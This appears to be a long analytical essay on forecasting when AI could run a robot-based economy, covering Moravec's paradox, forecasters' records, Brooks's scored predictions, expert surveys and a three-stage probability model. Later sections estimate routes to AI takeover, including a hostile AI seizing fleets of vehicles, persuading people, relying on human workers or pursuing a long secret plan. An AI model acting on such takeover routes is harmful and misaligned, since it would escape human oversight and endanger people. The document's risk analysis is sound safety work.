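### Moravec's paradox

People find it easy to walk, see and pick things up, and hard to play chess or do algebra, but for machines it is often the other way round. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. The usual explanation is that animals' senses and movements evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and we use the resulting skills without noticing how. Algebra is recent, and we do it slowly and consciously, so we can write down the steps for a computer.

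*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives two good examples of the limitations of present-day robots. A four-year-old can walk into a strange house, open a door with a kind of handle they have never seen, and close it safely behind them. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were light enough. Brooks knew of no robot that could do either.

According to the paradox, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that no language model in Artificial Analysis' test could get a single item of laundry into a washing machine. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence that robots will soon be good plumbers, nor does failure at plumbing give us much reason to expect AI to struggle with science.

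But the paradox doesn't predict how long the hard tasks will stay hard. A toddler can easily recognize a dog in a photograph, but for decades computers couldn't do it reliably. Around 2012, deep neural networks suddenly beat the older methods. The evolutionary explanation doesn't rule out a similar improvement in robots' manual skill. A robot that learns from recordings of people at work gets some of the benefit of their evolved skill without anyone having to write down how that skill works.

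The paradox also seems convincing partly because of the examples people choose. Telling day from night is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting the weather two months ahead is hard for both, but people rarely mention such cases because they aren't surprising. To find out how strong the pattern is, someone would have to choose tasks without knowing the results and then compare people with machines on all of them.

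### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 contest among 169 people. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

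| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four misses aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models caused them all. Still, both groups clearly underestimated the pace of progress, though the experts did so by less.

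The same people were too optimistic about two physical technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000. The machines removed about 10,000. So both groups underestimated what software could do and overestimated how much industrial equipment people would build. That fits Lee's view, but two climate technologies are a small sample, and both depend heavily on government support.

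Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. These did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but even the median didn't beat projecting the trend forward. This is a good reason to start from a measured trend where one exists, but nobody has one for touch-sensitive hands.

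The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk, so listening to whoever forecast best is unlikely to settle the argument about extinction.

Later forecasts about mathematics were also too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6% chance each year, but AI did so within about twelve months.

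It was one of many such results. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

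An AI limitation can suddenly disappear for some tasks and remain for most of the others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and, in early October, released results on 372, calling 63% of those fully solved. That may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, but the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

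Mathematics had some advantages over dexterity that made sudden progress easier. By Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate, each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, and 42% of the results came with a proof that a computer could check. A company can also run thousands of attempts at once on chips it already owns. Repairs are much harder to simulate and check, so I expect sudden progress to reach them last, well after skills such as walking.

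### Forecasts that were too fast

Driverless cars are the best-known case. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made about them by 2017. By January 2026, 18 had passed their dates, some by as much as seven years, and none had come true. More recent promises have done no better. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company's robotaxi service in Austin would grow from 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double it. He had also wanted the service to be in six more cities by then, and it reached none of them.

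Air taxis did even worse. A 2022 market report forecast $1.5 billion of worldwide revenue for electric air taxis in 2025, but the actual revenue from flights was zero.

The boldest promise about home robots in Brooks's essay isn't due yet. The head of a humanoid company has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If makers build 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and triple their output every year, they will have built about 6.5 million worldwide by the end of 2030. If they quadruple it every year, the total will be about 18 million, and most of those would have to go to American homes. So the promise is not quite impossible, but it would take faster growth than almost anyone expects and a robot that people want at home.

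We shouldn't assume that these failures cancel out the errors in the slow forecasts, because the executives, unlike the contestants in the 2022 tournament, were selling something. Many people in the humanoid business are more cautious than its boldest chief executives. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which the founder of one robot company compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer from the 1990s.

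People who had no product to sell are a fairer comparison, and they also sometimes expected progress too soon. The tournament's forecasters did so for hydrogen and carbon capture, and Brooks did so for electric cars. He said in 2018 that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

Some physical technology advances faster than forecasters expect. Brooks did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, a very complicated physical machine. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year. Analysts have also recently underestimated humanoid shipments. Physical technology is often late, but a forecaster who always assumes a delay will miss the cases that matter most.

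### How Brooks keeps score

Few sceptics have risked being proved wrong as openly as Brooks. On January 1, 2018 he published predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight with dates attached, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In some he also gives a year by which it will have happened, and for the developments he doubts most he says "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

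His verdict on driverless taxis shows how much a score can depend on definitions. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But instead of marking himself wrong, he put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what companies had promised. In 2017 "driverless" meant that nobody would have to help the car, and Waymo's cars still need human help. He adds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house.

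Brooks later used a looser definition for a related prediction, that such taxis would not be in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He decided to count services like Waymo's, which have people helping remotely, because the world had "changed out from under" him. This made it harder for him to be right, so he wasn't cheating, but the two predictions no longer use the same test. Both are safe under the strict definition. Under the looser one, the 50-city prediction is still very likely to hold, but the 2032 prediction was about eight years too slow, unless his complaint about drop-off points is enough to save it.

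The better definition depends on the purpose. The strict one is better for judging whether AI could keep a transport system running after every human had died, because a car that needs a remote assistant would eventually get stuck. The looser one is better for judging how soon machines will take taxi drivers' jobs, or how many vehicles a hostile AI could seize by breaking into one company. By the looser definition, Brooks's forecast was much too slow. A sceptic may be right that these cars aren't self-sufficient and still underestimate the danger.

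Brooks's predictions have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, and he says that overall he was a little too optimistic. He expected talking assistants with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and admits that was too early. He also predicted that some big city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now considers that prediction in grave danger. He was right that a "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key idea, though he did not foresee that it would be language models.

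His predictions about robots have held up well, at least as lower limits. In 2018 he thought it would be at least 2025 before a laboratory demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, and at least 2026 for one that could get around almost any American home. By the summer of 2026 he still knew of no convincing demonstration of either. To pass his test, a home robot has to cope with steps, and he says even one step has been too much for the machines that navigate best indoors.

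In 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, adding "(I hope!)". In 2025, he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He hasn't withdrawn the earlier prediction, and together the two allow for good hands between 2036 and 2040, within the horizon of ten to fifteen years. Brooks now sounds gloomier than he did in 2018, but even he, one of the field's best-known sceptics, has never said that hands will take fifty years.

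His lists of what robots can't do yet go out of date faster than his forecasts. In January 2026 he gave twelve reasons to doubt the promises of humanoid companies, the first being that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work. By November, humanoids had sorted brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Other items, such as batteries that last minutes instead of hours, need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

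### What surveys say about physical work

Small changes in a survey's wording can move its forecasts by decades, so surveys may be no better a guide than one man's predictions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the typical forecast for the full automation of labour was decades later than the forecast for machines able to do every task. This makes little sense, because a machine that could do all the tasks in an occupation could do the job. Respondents may have pictured desk work when asked about tasks, and nursing or plumbing when asked about occupations. The gap is therefore poor evidence that physical work will take decades longer to automate.

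AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two kinds of answer and finds that the median expert thinks it 20% likely that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. These figures come from curves that the analysts fitted to other answers, since none of the experts had answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

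Newer surveys often leave out physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an expert panel's forecasts from April and May 2026, and its definition of artificial general intelligence covers only mainly non-physical occupations. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

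Multiplying these gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039 for office work alone. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which also has to run mines and power stations, will more likely than not arrive by 2036, so either her forecast is far too early or the panel's is far too late.

Some evidence already suggests that the panel expects software progress to be too slow. It forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours. The same experts didn't expect an eight-hour task until 2030. If the task length at the 80% level keeps doubling every 131 to 197 days, as METR found for the 50% level, models will reach eight hours around the turn of 2027. I would therefore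 move the panel's dates for office work earlier, perhaps by a lot, but its errors about software don't justify moving anyone's dates for robots by the same amount.

The wording of an earlier question to the same panel was also misleading. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the average doesn't determine that probability. It would be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid". It would also be 23% if every expert were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes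 the problem, and the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it corrected its wording.

On household robots, the forecasts seem to conflict mainly because they are about different machines:

- In 2020 and 2021 an expert panel estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. A reader cites this figure in the discussion of the survey error, and reasonably asks what it would mean to automate 47% of the washing-up.
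- The same reader quotes Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst with a reputation for optimism about robots, who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for chores is about a decade away.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people together give a 74% chance that a robot costing less than $20,000 and able to pick up new jobs from video will be on sale before 2030.

The Metaculus question is about a robot's price and how it learns, so a robot could meet the criteria even if it often broke dishes. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000. Jonas is talking about a machine that does the housework. Self-sufficient AI would need robots that can repair other robots, which neither forecast covers.

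### Four tests for a limitation

Since neither optimists nor sceptics have a record good enough to follow blindly, it is better to examine each limitation separately. Four questions help.

**Has anyone measured the limitation over time?** A single failed demonstration shows what a system can't do now, but not whether it is improving. Mathematics had public lists that could be used to track progress, such as the website described in Quanta Magazine (2026) where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", though some turned out to have been solved years before. Robotics has a few similar lists, but most are less than two years old.

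**Is the limitation shrinking, and why?** If more data or computing is enough to shrink it, companies can buy progress, and they are already spending heavily on both. If it takes a new kind of sensor, we can't predict when that sensor will arrive from past gains from data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of future advances will depend on high-quality training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the real world. Spending is a more predictable way to get the data than to get the understanding.

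**Must AI overcome the limitation to cause a catastrophe?** Even a severe, lasting limitation offers no protection if AI can cause a catastrophe without overcoming it, as Smith realised when he stopped relying on the weakness of robots.

**Has a similar limitation fallen suddenly?** Limitations should count as similar when engineers can try and check solutions to them in much the same way. A model's progress from failed multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to expect surprises in chip design, where software can check much of the work, but a weaker reason to expect them in plumbing.

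### Touch

Nobody has a long record of how well robots feel what they are holding. The closest substitute is Brooks's rough judgement of robot hands. In 2018 he saw no improvement over forty years in the hands and grippers widely used in industry. Eight years later he reported much better suction grippers but very slow progress on jointed hands. This suggests that touch is improving slowly, but Brooks was judging hands in use, which would change only after a better hand had left the laboratory.

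We know more about ways around the problem. Physical Intelligence quickly succeeded at most of Holson's household challenges without force sensors, suddenly reducing a closely related limitation. This progress came from better training on existing robot hardware, so it could continue without a new invention.

Robots' limited sense of touch deserves moderate weight in judging a robot-run economy, because repairs would often need touch unless an AI redesigned the equipment. Brooks himself now thinks the next advances in dexterity may come from special-purpose grippers, and that human hands may not be the best design for most tasks. The limitation deserves almost no weight in judging a takeover that relies on human workers, because they could do the tasks that need touch.

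### Reliability

Reliability is better measured. Playground's figures show robots completing more tasks at least 80% of the time, and a few companies report 99% success on narrow jobs. Epoch AI sees early evidence that adapting a broadly trained robotics model is starting to work better than training a new one for each task, as happened with language models last decade. If so, gains in reliability on one job should increasingly help with others.

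But 80% is far below what a power station needs, and there is no public record of general-purpose robots improving from 99% to 99.99%. Driverless cars, the closest comparison, took about a decade to do so. Wear is a separate problem, though an easier one for arms than for hands. A robot arm that Brooks's former company sold to a factory in Oregon shut down in late 2025 after 35,236 hours, the equivalent of about four years of continuous running.

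Rare events are hard because they often affect every machine at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections. Waymo then updated the software to let the cars decide for themselves more often. That may well fix the problem, but it was revealed only by a real power cut. An AI population without people would face many such surprises and couldn't ask a person for help.

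I would therefore give reliability more weight than touch for any route that ends with AI looking after itself. People who say robots are too unreliable to be dangerous are usually thinking of this kind of work, such as running a factory. Reliability should count for much less in an attack, because a drone that hits its target three times out of four is a formidable weapon, and an AI trying to break into a laboratory needs to succeed only once.

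### Long-term memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and what it learns on a job doesn't normally change the model itself. In January 2026 both Cotra and Brooks listed memory among AI's weaknesses. Brooks thinks a fix will need some way to store particular experiences, and probably a model that keeps updating as it works. He said people were working on both but more work was needed.

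METR's time horizons measure this limitation only indirectly. A model that can finish a twelve-hour task must keep track of what it is doing throughout, but it could do so by writing notes to itself, and it might still fail to improve at a job over several months. Notes are a crude substitute for memory, but they may be enough for many purposes.

Memory matters for most routes in which an AI acts on its own, because an AI can't carry out a two-year secret plan without remembering it. It also matters for robots, because a machine that maintains an old power station has to learn how that station behaves. It matters little when a terrorist asks an AI for help with a pathogen, because the terrorist can remember the project himself.

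Even so, a sceptic should give less weight to AI's limited memory than to its limits in touch or reliability. Researchers can test a new kind of memory entirely in software, they have a strong commercial reason to build one, and AI systems already do much of the engineering. Once a new kind works, a company could add it to every copy of its model within days, including the copies that control robots.

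## Put the estimates together and keep them up to date

Any date for self-sufficient AI depends on guesses about how soon AI can control robots, how soon those robots become reliable, and how fast factories can make them. Writing the guesses down as numbers shows which ones affect the date most. The example below uses illustrative durations that fit the evidence so far but that nobody has measured.

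### A forecast in three stages

The control stage ends when AI can direct robots to do every job in the supply chain for chips and power, including jobs in places it has never seen. The reliability stage ends when those robots can work for months and repair one another. The production stage ends when there are 100 million of these robots. Each stage has a fast, a middle and a slow duration, all equally likely.

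| Stage (illustrative) | Fast | Middle | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, from the end of 2026 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Reliability, once control is good enough | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Production, starting from today's output | 6 years | 10 years | 16 years |

The slow value for reliability is about the time driverless cars took to get from 99% to 99.99%. The production values correspond to yearly output that quadruples, doubles or grows by half.

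If each stage had to wait for the one before it, the 27 possible combinations would take between 11 and 38 years. But companies are already building robot factories, so the stages will overlap. If the factories can still be used but today's robots turn out to be useless, makers might need at least five more years to build a fleet once they have a reliable design. If Cotra is right that today's robot bodies are nearly good enough, the robots will remain useful too, and production can run alongside the other two stages from the start.

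| Assumption about overlap | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Within 20 years | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 15% | 33% | 23 years |
| Factories carry over | 7% | 22% | 67% | 18 years |
| Factories and robots carry over | 22% | 44% | 89% | 16 years |

Two people who agree on every duration could still differ by more than 50 percentage points on the chance by 2046, only because they assume different amounts of overlap.

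The five-year minimum is probably a little too short. Epoch AI imagines demand for humanoids surging at the end of 2027, and considers output of 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. If output then doubled every year, the hundred-millionth robot would be built six or seven years after the surge began. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Current world production of reducers, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints, is also only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The minimum is set at five years because a later surge would start from a bigger industry.

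*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses a smoother production schedule. It starts with 10,000 humanoids in 2025, assumes a billion in 2050, and takes the shape of the curve between them from a Morgan Stanley projection for the United States. The curve passes 100 million humanoids worldwide in about 2039. Because the billion is an assumption, the curve is a scenario for planning and not evidence that 2039 is likely.

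The 27 combinations also treat the stages as independent, so a fast first stage doesn't make the next one more likely to be fast. Cotra's argument implies that the stages are linked, because AI that speeds up research would shorten all three. If the stages were always fast together, middling together or slow together, the totals in the second row would be 10, 16 or 27 years, and the chance within ten years would be 33% instead of 7%. Someone who multiplies separate guesses about each stage is therefore rejecting much of Cotra's case, perhaps without realizing it.

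### Routes that don't wait for robots

The chance that self-sufficient AI leads to catastrophe is a separate guess from the chance that such AI is developed, and it rests on different evidence. Scott Alexander keeps the two apart in his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then gives even odds that the "point of no return", when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, comes within ten years after that.

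Alexander then puts the chance that the first such AIs would want to eliminate people at 20%. He thinks it would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encouraged. Better safety work could therefore greatly reduce the danger without changing the date. If the AIs don't want to eliminate people, he still sees a 30% chance that they, a tyrannical regime or a war permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Together, these estimates give about a 44% chance of either kind of catastrophe if AI reaches the point of no return (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30).

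Alexander thinks the easiest way for AI to reach that point is to become extremely good at persuasion, which requires no robots. The next table adds routes like this to the robot forecast for the 15 years to 2041. The 22% comes from the row in which factories carry over, and the other inputs are invented.

| Route (illustrative) | Capability exists by 2041 | Catastrophe by 2041, if it exists | Both |
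| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-run economy | 22% | 15% | 3.3% |
| Takeover that relies on human workers | 50% | 6% | 3.0% |
| Engineered pathogens | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |

To combine the routes, multiply the chances that each one doesn't happen and subtract the result from one:

1 − 0.967 × 0.970 × 0.993 ≈ 6.9%

If robotics then runs five years late, the chance of a robot-run economy by 2041 falls from 22% to 7%, but the total falls only to 4.7%. Even if robots never become good enough, the total is still 3.7%. Someone who thinks a takeover through human workers is nearly impossible would get a very different result, and would have good reason to care much more about robots.

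The calculation treats the routes as independent, which makes the total slightly too high if one hostile AI would use several of them. That error is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the 15% and 6% estimates, which are based on hardly any evidence.

### Yearly chances

Forecasts over different periods are easier to compare as hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If it is the same every year, a probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly rate of

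h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Cotra's 50% within ten years is about 6.7% a year. Lee's upper limit of 10% within twenty years is about 0.5% a year. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, but that estimate is for extinction itself. Irving's 50% has no deadline, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate.

A constant rate doesn't fit Lee's other answers. At 0.5% a year, his median would be about 130 years away, but he says 50. The rate has to average about 1.9% a year, nearly four times as high, for the chance to grow from 10% by year 20 to 50% by year 50. That makes sense for someone who thinks the necessary robots are a long way off but will probably arrive eventually. Since he also gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens, the rate must later fall.

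Cotra's rate can't really be constant either, because a 6.7% chance that AI will be running its own mines and power stations by the end of next year seems too high. If the chance were zero for the first three years, it would have to be about 9.4% in each of the next seven for the total to reach 50%.

A hazard rate can also rise and then fall. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a book on existential risk, forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He gives it a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within five years, a median of 2038, and a 10% chance of taking more than a century. Those figures imply a hazard rate of about 4.4% a year for the first five years, about 6.5% from then until 2038, and under 2% on average after that. *Toby Ord on where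 AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives a reason for the fall. If enlarging AI systems hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, Ord thinks it may take a conceptual breakthrough, which can't be scheduled.

### When to average Cotra and Lee

If Cotra's annual rate stayed at 6.7%, the chance of self-sufficient AI by year 20 would be 75%. Lee's estimate for the same year is below 10%. Weighting the two equally gives a chance of at most about 43%. If Lee's annual rate rose to 1.9% after year 20, the combined median would be about 25 years away, in 2051.

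This simple average is correct if exactly one of Cotra and Lee understands the problem and you can't tell which. It is less suitable if both are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. A common alternative is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Cotra's 75% is odds of 3 to 1 and Lee's 10% is 1 to 9, so the geometric mean gives about 37%.

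The two methods differ more when one forecast is tiny. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of one expert who says 1% and another who says 10%. The simple average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the forecasts are for a catastrophe, using the simple average could nearly double the amount worth spending on prevention.

A simple average can also be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors tend to push averages toward 50%, and moving them back toward 0 or 100% makes them more accurate. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, add that forecasters often disagree because they have different information, and that this matters more than random error. If ten people each have separate evidence that an event is likely, their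 combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the group should be more confident than its average member. This reasoning doesn't apply to Cotra and Lee, because their evidence points in opposite directions.

Averaging them also hides the reason they disagree, which is whether better AI research will speed up the physical work too. Self-sufficient AI will probably exist by 2036 if Cotra is right, but will more likely come after 2070 if Lee is. A plan built around 2051 would be far too late in the first case and decades too early in the second. It is better to keep both models, plan for each, and use the average only when a decision depends on the total probability.

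The weights should change as time passes. The chance of ten years passing without self-sufficient AI is 50% under Cotra's model and about 95% under Lee's. If that happens, the weight on Cotra's model should fall from 50% to about 35%, even without other evidence.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observation that would shift a forecast, named in advance along with the direction and size of the shift. The kinds of signpost in this table come mostly from Cotra and Lee, but the thresholds are illustrative and apply to the end of 2028.

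| Signpost | Latest value | Favours a fast model | Favours a slow model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids built in a year | About 54,000 in 2026 | Over 400,000 | Under 120,000 |
| Hours a humanoid works between repairs by a person | No public figure for a large fleet | Over 2,000 | Under 200 |
| Success at chores in unfamiliar homes | 75% to 95% at folding clothes, in a company's own tests | Over 95% on 50 different chores | Under 60% |
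| Chip and power production without people | Nobody has mapped it | A chip plant runs for a month with nobody on site, repairs included | People still step in every day |
| People the AI industry needs | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A careful count falls by half | The count stays flat or rises |

Humanoid robot output is the easiest figure to follow, but also the easiest to misread. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of 2026 Chinese shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that in September the robot maker UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes. At that speed, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly 200 eight-hour shifts. If the same line ran day and night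 and never lacked parts, it could nearly match the world's output for 2026.

But Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, warns that production has exceeded proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough. A forecaster should therefore count humanoids in paid industrial work separately from total production, and give a jump in that total little weight if the robots still need frequent repairs.

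Cotra and Lee would read some of the same evidence differently. Suppose 2028 brings many more robot arms and driverless trucks but few humanoids. Lee expects specialised machines to keep needing human help, so he would take this as a sign that people will keep an essential role, and he could reasonably move his date further away. Cotra would count any automation of the chip and power industries as progress, whatever kind of machine did it, so she could reasonably move her date closer. They should agree beforehand on what such a year would mean.

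The number of people the AI industry needs is hard to measure because it differs from the number it employs. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes a shortage of electricians, pipefitters and welders to build American data centres, and the main electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. Employment could grow for years while the number of people needed per data centre fell. A useful measure would be how many people could stop work for a year before the existing chips began to fail faster than anyone could replace them.

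Prediction sites offer a rough check. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters together expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. That is close to the middle value for control in the example, although a house is much simpler than a chip plant. On another question, 31 forecasters give an 80% chance that somebody will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project would show only that investors or a government believed in the robots. Both groups of forecasters are small.

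### Updating on one signpost

Suppose you give even odds to a fast model like Cotra's and a slow one like Lee's. You judge that the fast model gives a 60% chance of more than 400,000 humanoids in 2028 and the slow one gives 20%, so the observation is three times as likely under the fast model. If it happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three:

1:1 × 3 = 3:1

The fast model's probability rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the upper bound on the chance of self-sufficient AI by year 20 from 43% to 59%.

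If makers don't reach 400,000, that result had a 40% chance under the fast model and an 80% chance under the slow one. The odds become 1 to 2, and the fast model's probability falls to 33%. Before 2028, you would have expected makers to reach 400,000 with a probability of 40% and to fall short with a probability of 60%, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% gives the original 50%. Your current estimate should always equal this weighted average of your possible future estimates, so anyone who is sure that the next two years will make them more worried should be more worried already.

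A second observation three times as likely under the fast model would raise that model's probability to 90%, but only if it was independent of the first. Rising orders for reducers, for example, are mostly the same evidence as rising humanoid output. Evidence about humanoids should hardly change the estimate for engineered pathogens.

A change in a published forecast shows how strong the forecasters think the new evidence is. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) listed a related question, whether a robot that learns tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, at 45%. By July 2026 that forecast had risen to 74%. The odds had grown by a factor of about 3.5, slightly more than in the example. Some of that increase may reflect a change in who was forecasting.

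It helps to revise a forecast on fixed dates and write down the reasons. The AI Futures Project plans to do this every quarter. This spring, when it moved its predicted dates earlier, it listed a new version of METR's measurements separately from the results of new models. Separating them helps readers avoid mistaking a better measurement of old progress for new progress.

Some evidence should prompt an immediate review. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests two triggers: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise forecasts that assume a long wait. For self-sufficient AI, these would be evidence for the start of Cotra's chain and should count for less than evidence about repairs.

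### When a distant date calls for action now

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a rule for deciding when to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's codes. As Wikipedia explains it, let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years it will take to switch to safe codes, and Z the years until such a computer exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, there is already a problem.

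The same reasoning applies to robots. If a security standard takes four years to introduce and robots sold before then last another ten, insecure robots will remain in use until 2040. The standard would be fully in time only if an AI able to seize those robots arrived after that.

Since nobody knows Z, the useful quantity is the chance that it is smaller than the preparation time. If safeguards need eight years, the chance that self-sufficient AI arrives first is about 43% at Cotra's yearly rate, 4% at Lee's, and 23% with equal weights on the two. Starting work on the safeguards five years from now instead raises the combined chance to 33%, even though the median of the combined forecast is 25 years away. These figures understate the urgency of safeguards against takeover, because takeover could happen before AI is self-sufficient.

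Ord warns against using the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find no eruption credible. He thinks it is also a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to lift, since it probably won't until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

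Long projects can also be worthwhile even though AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within that time, the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. Ord therefore wants some people to work on institutions and research fields that take a decade to build. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for technical safeguards but less so for treaties, which take years to negotiate however urgent the danger is.

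### The case against acting early

Early action can be expensive, and it can discredit the people who call for it. Ord notes that when a forecaster names a year, most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects this in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. A government that had imposed costly rules because of that date would find it harder to impose new ones later, when the danger might be closer.

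Rules written for today's world may also be wrong for the world in which advanced AI arrives. Ord says American export controls on chips could backfire if that takes until 2035, because China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but according to Wiblin he admits that it could provoke a backlash, let unused computing power pile up, or leave many competitors just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. Delay would also harm people if the AI it held back would have cured diseases.

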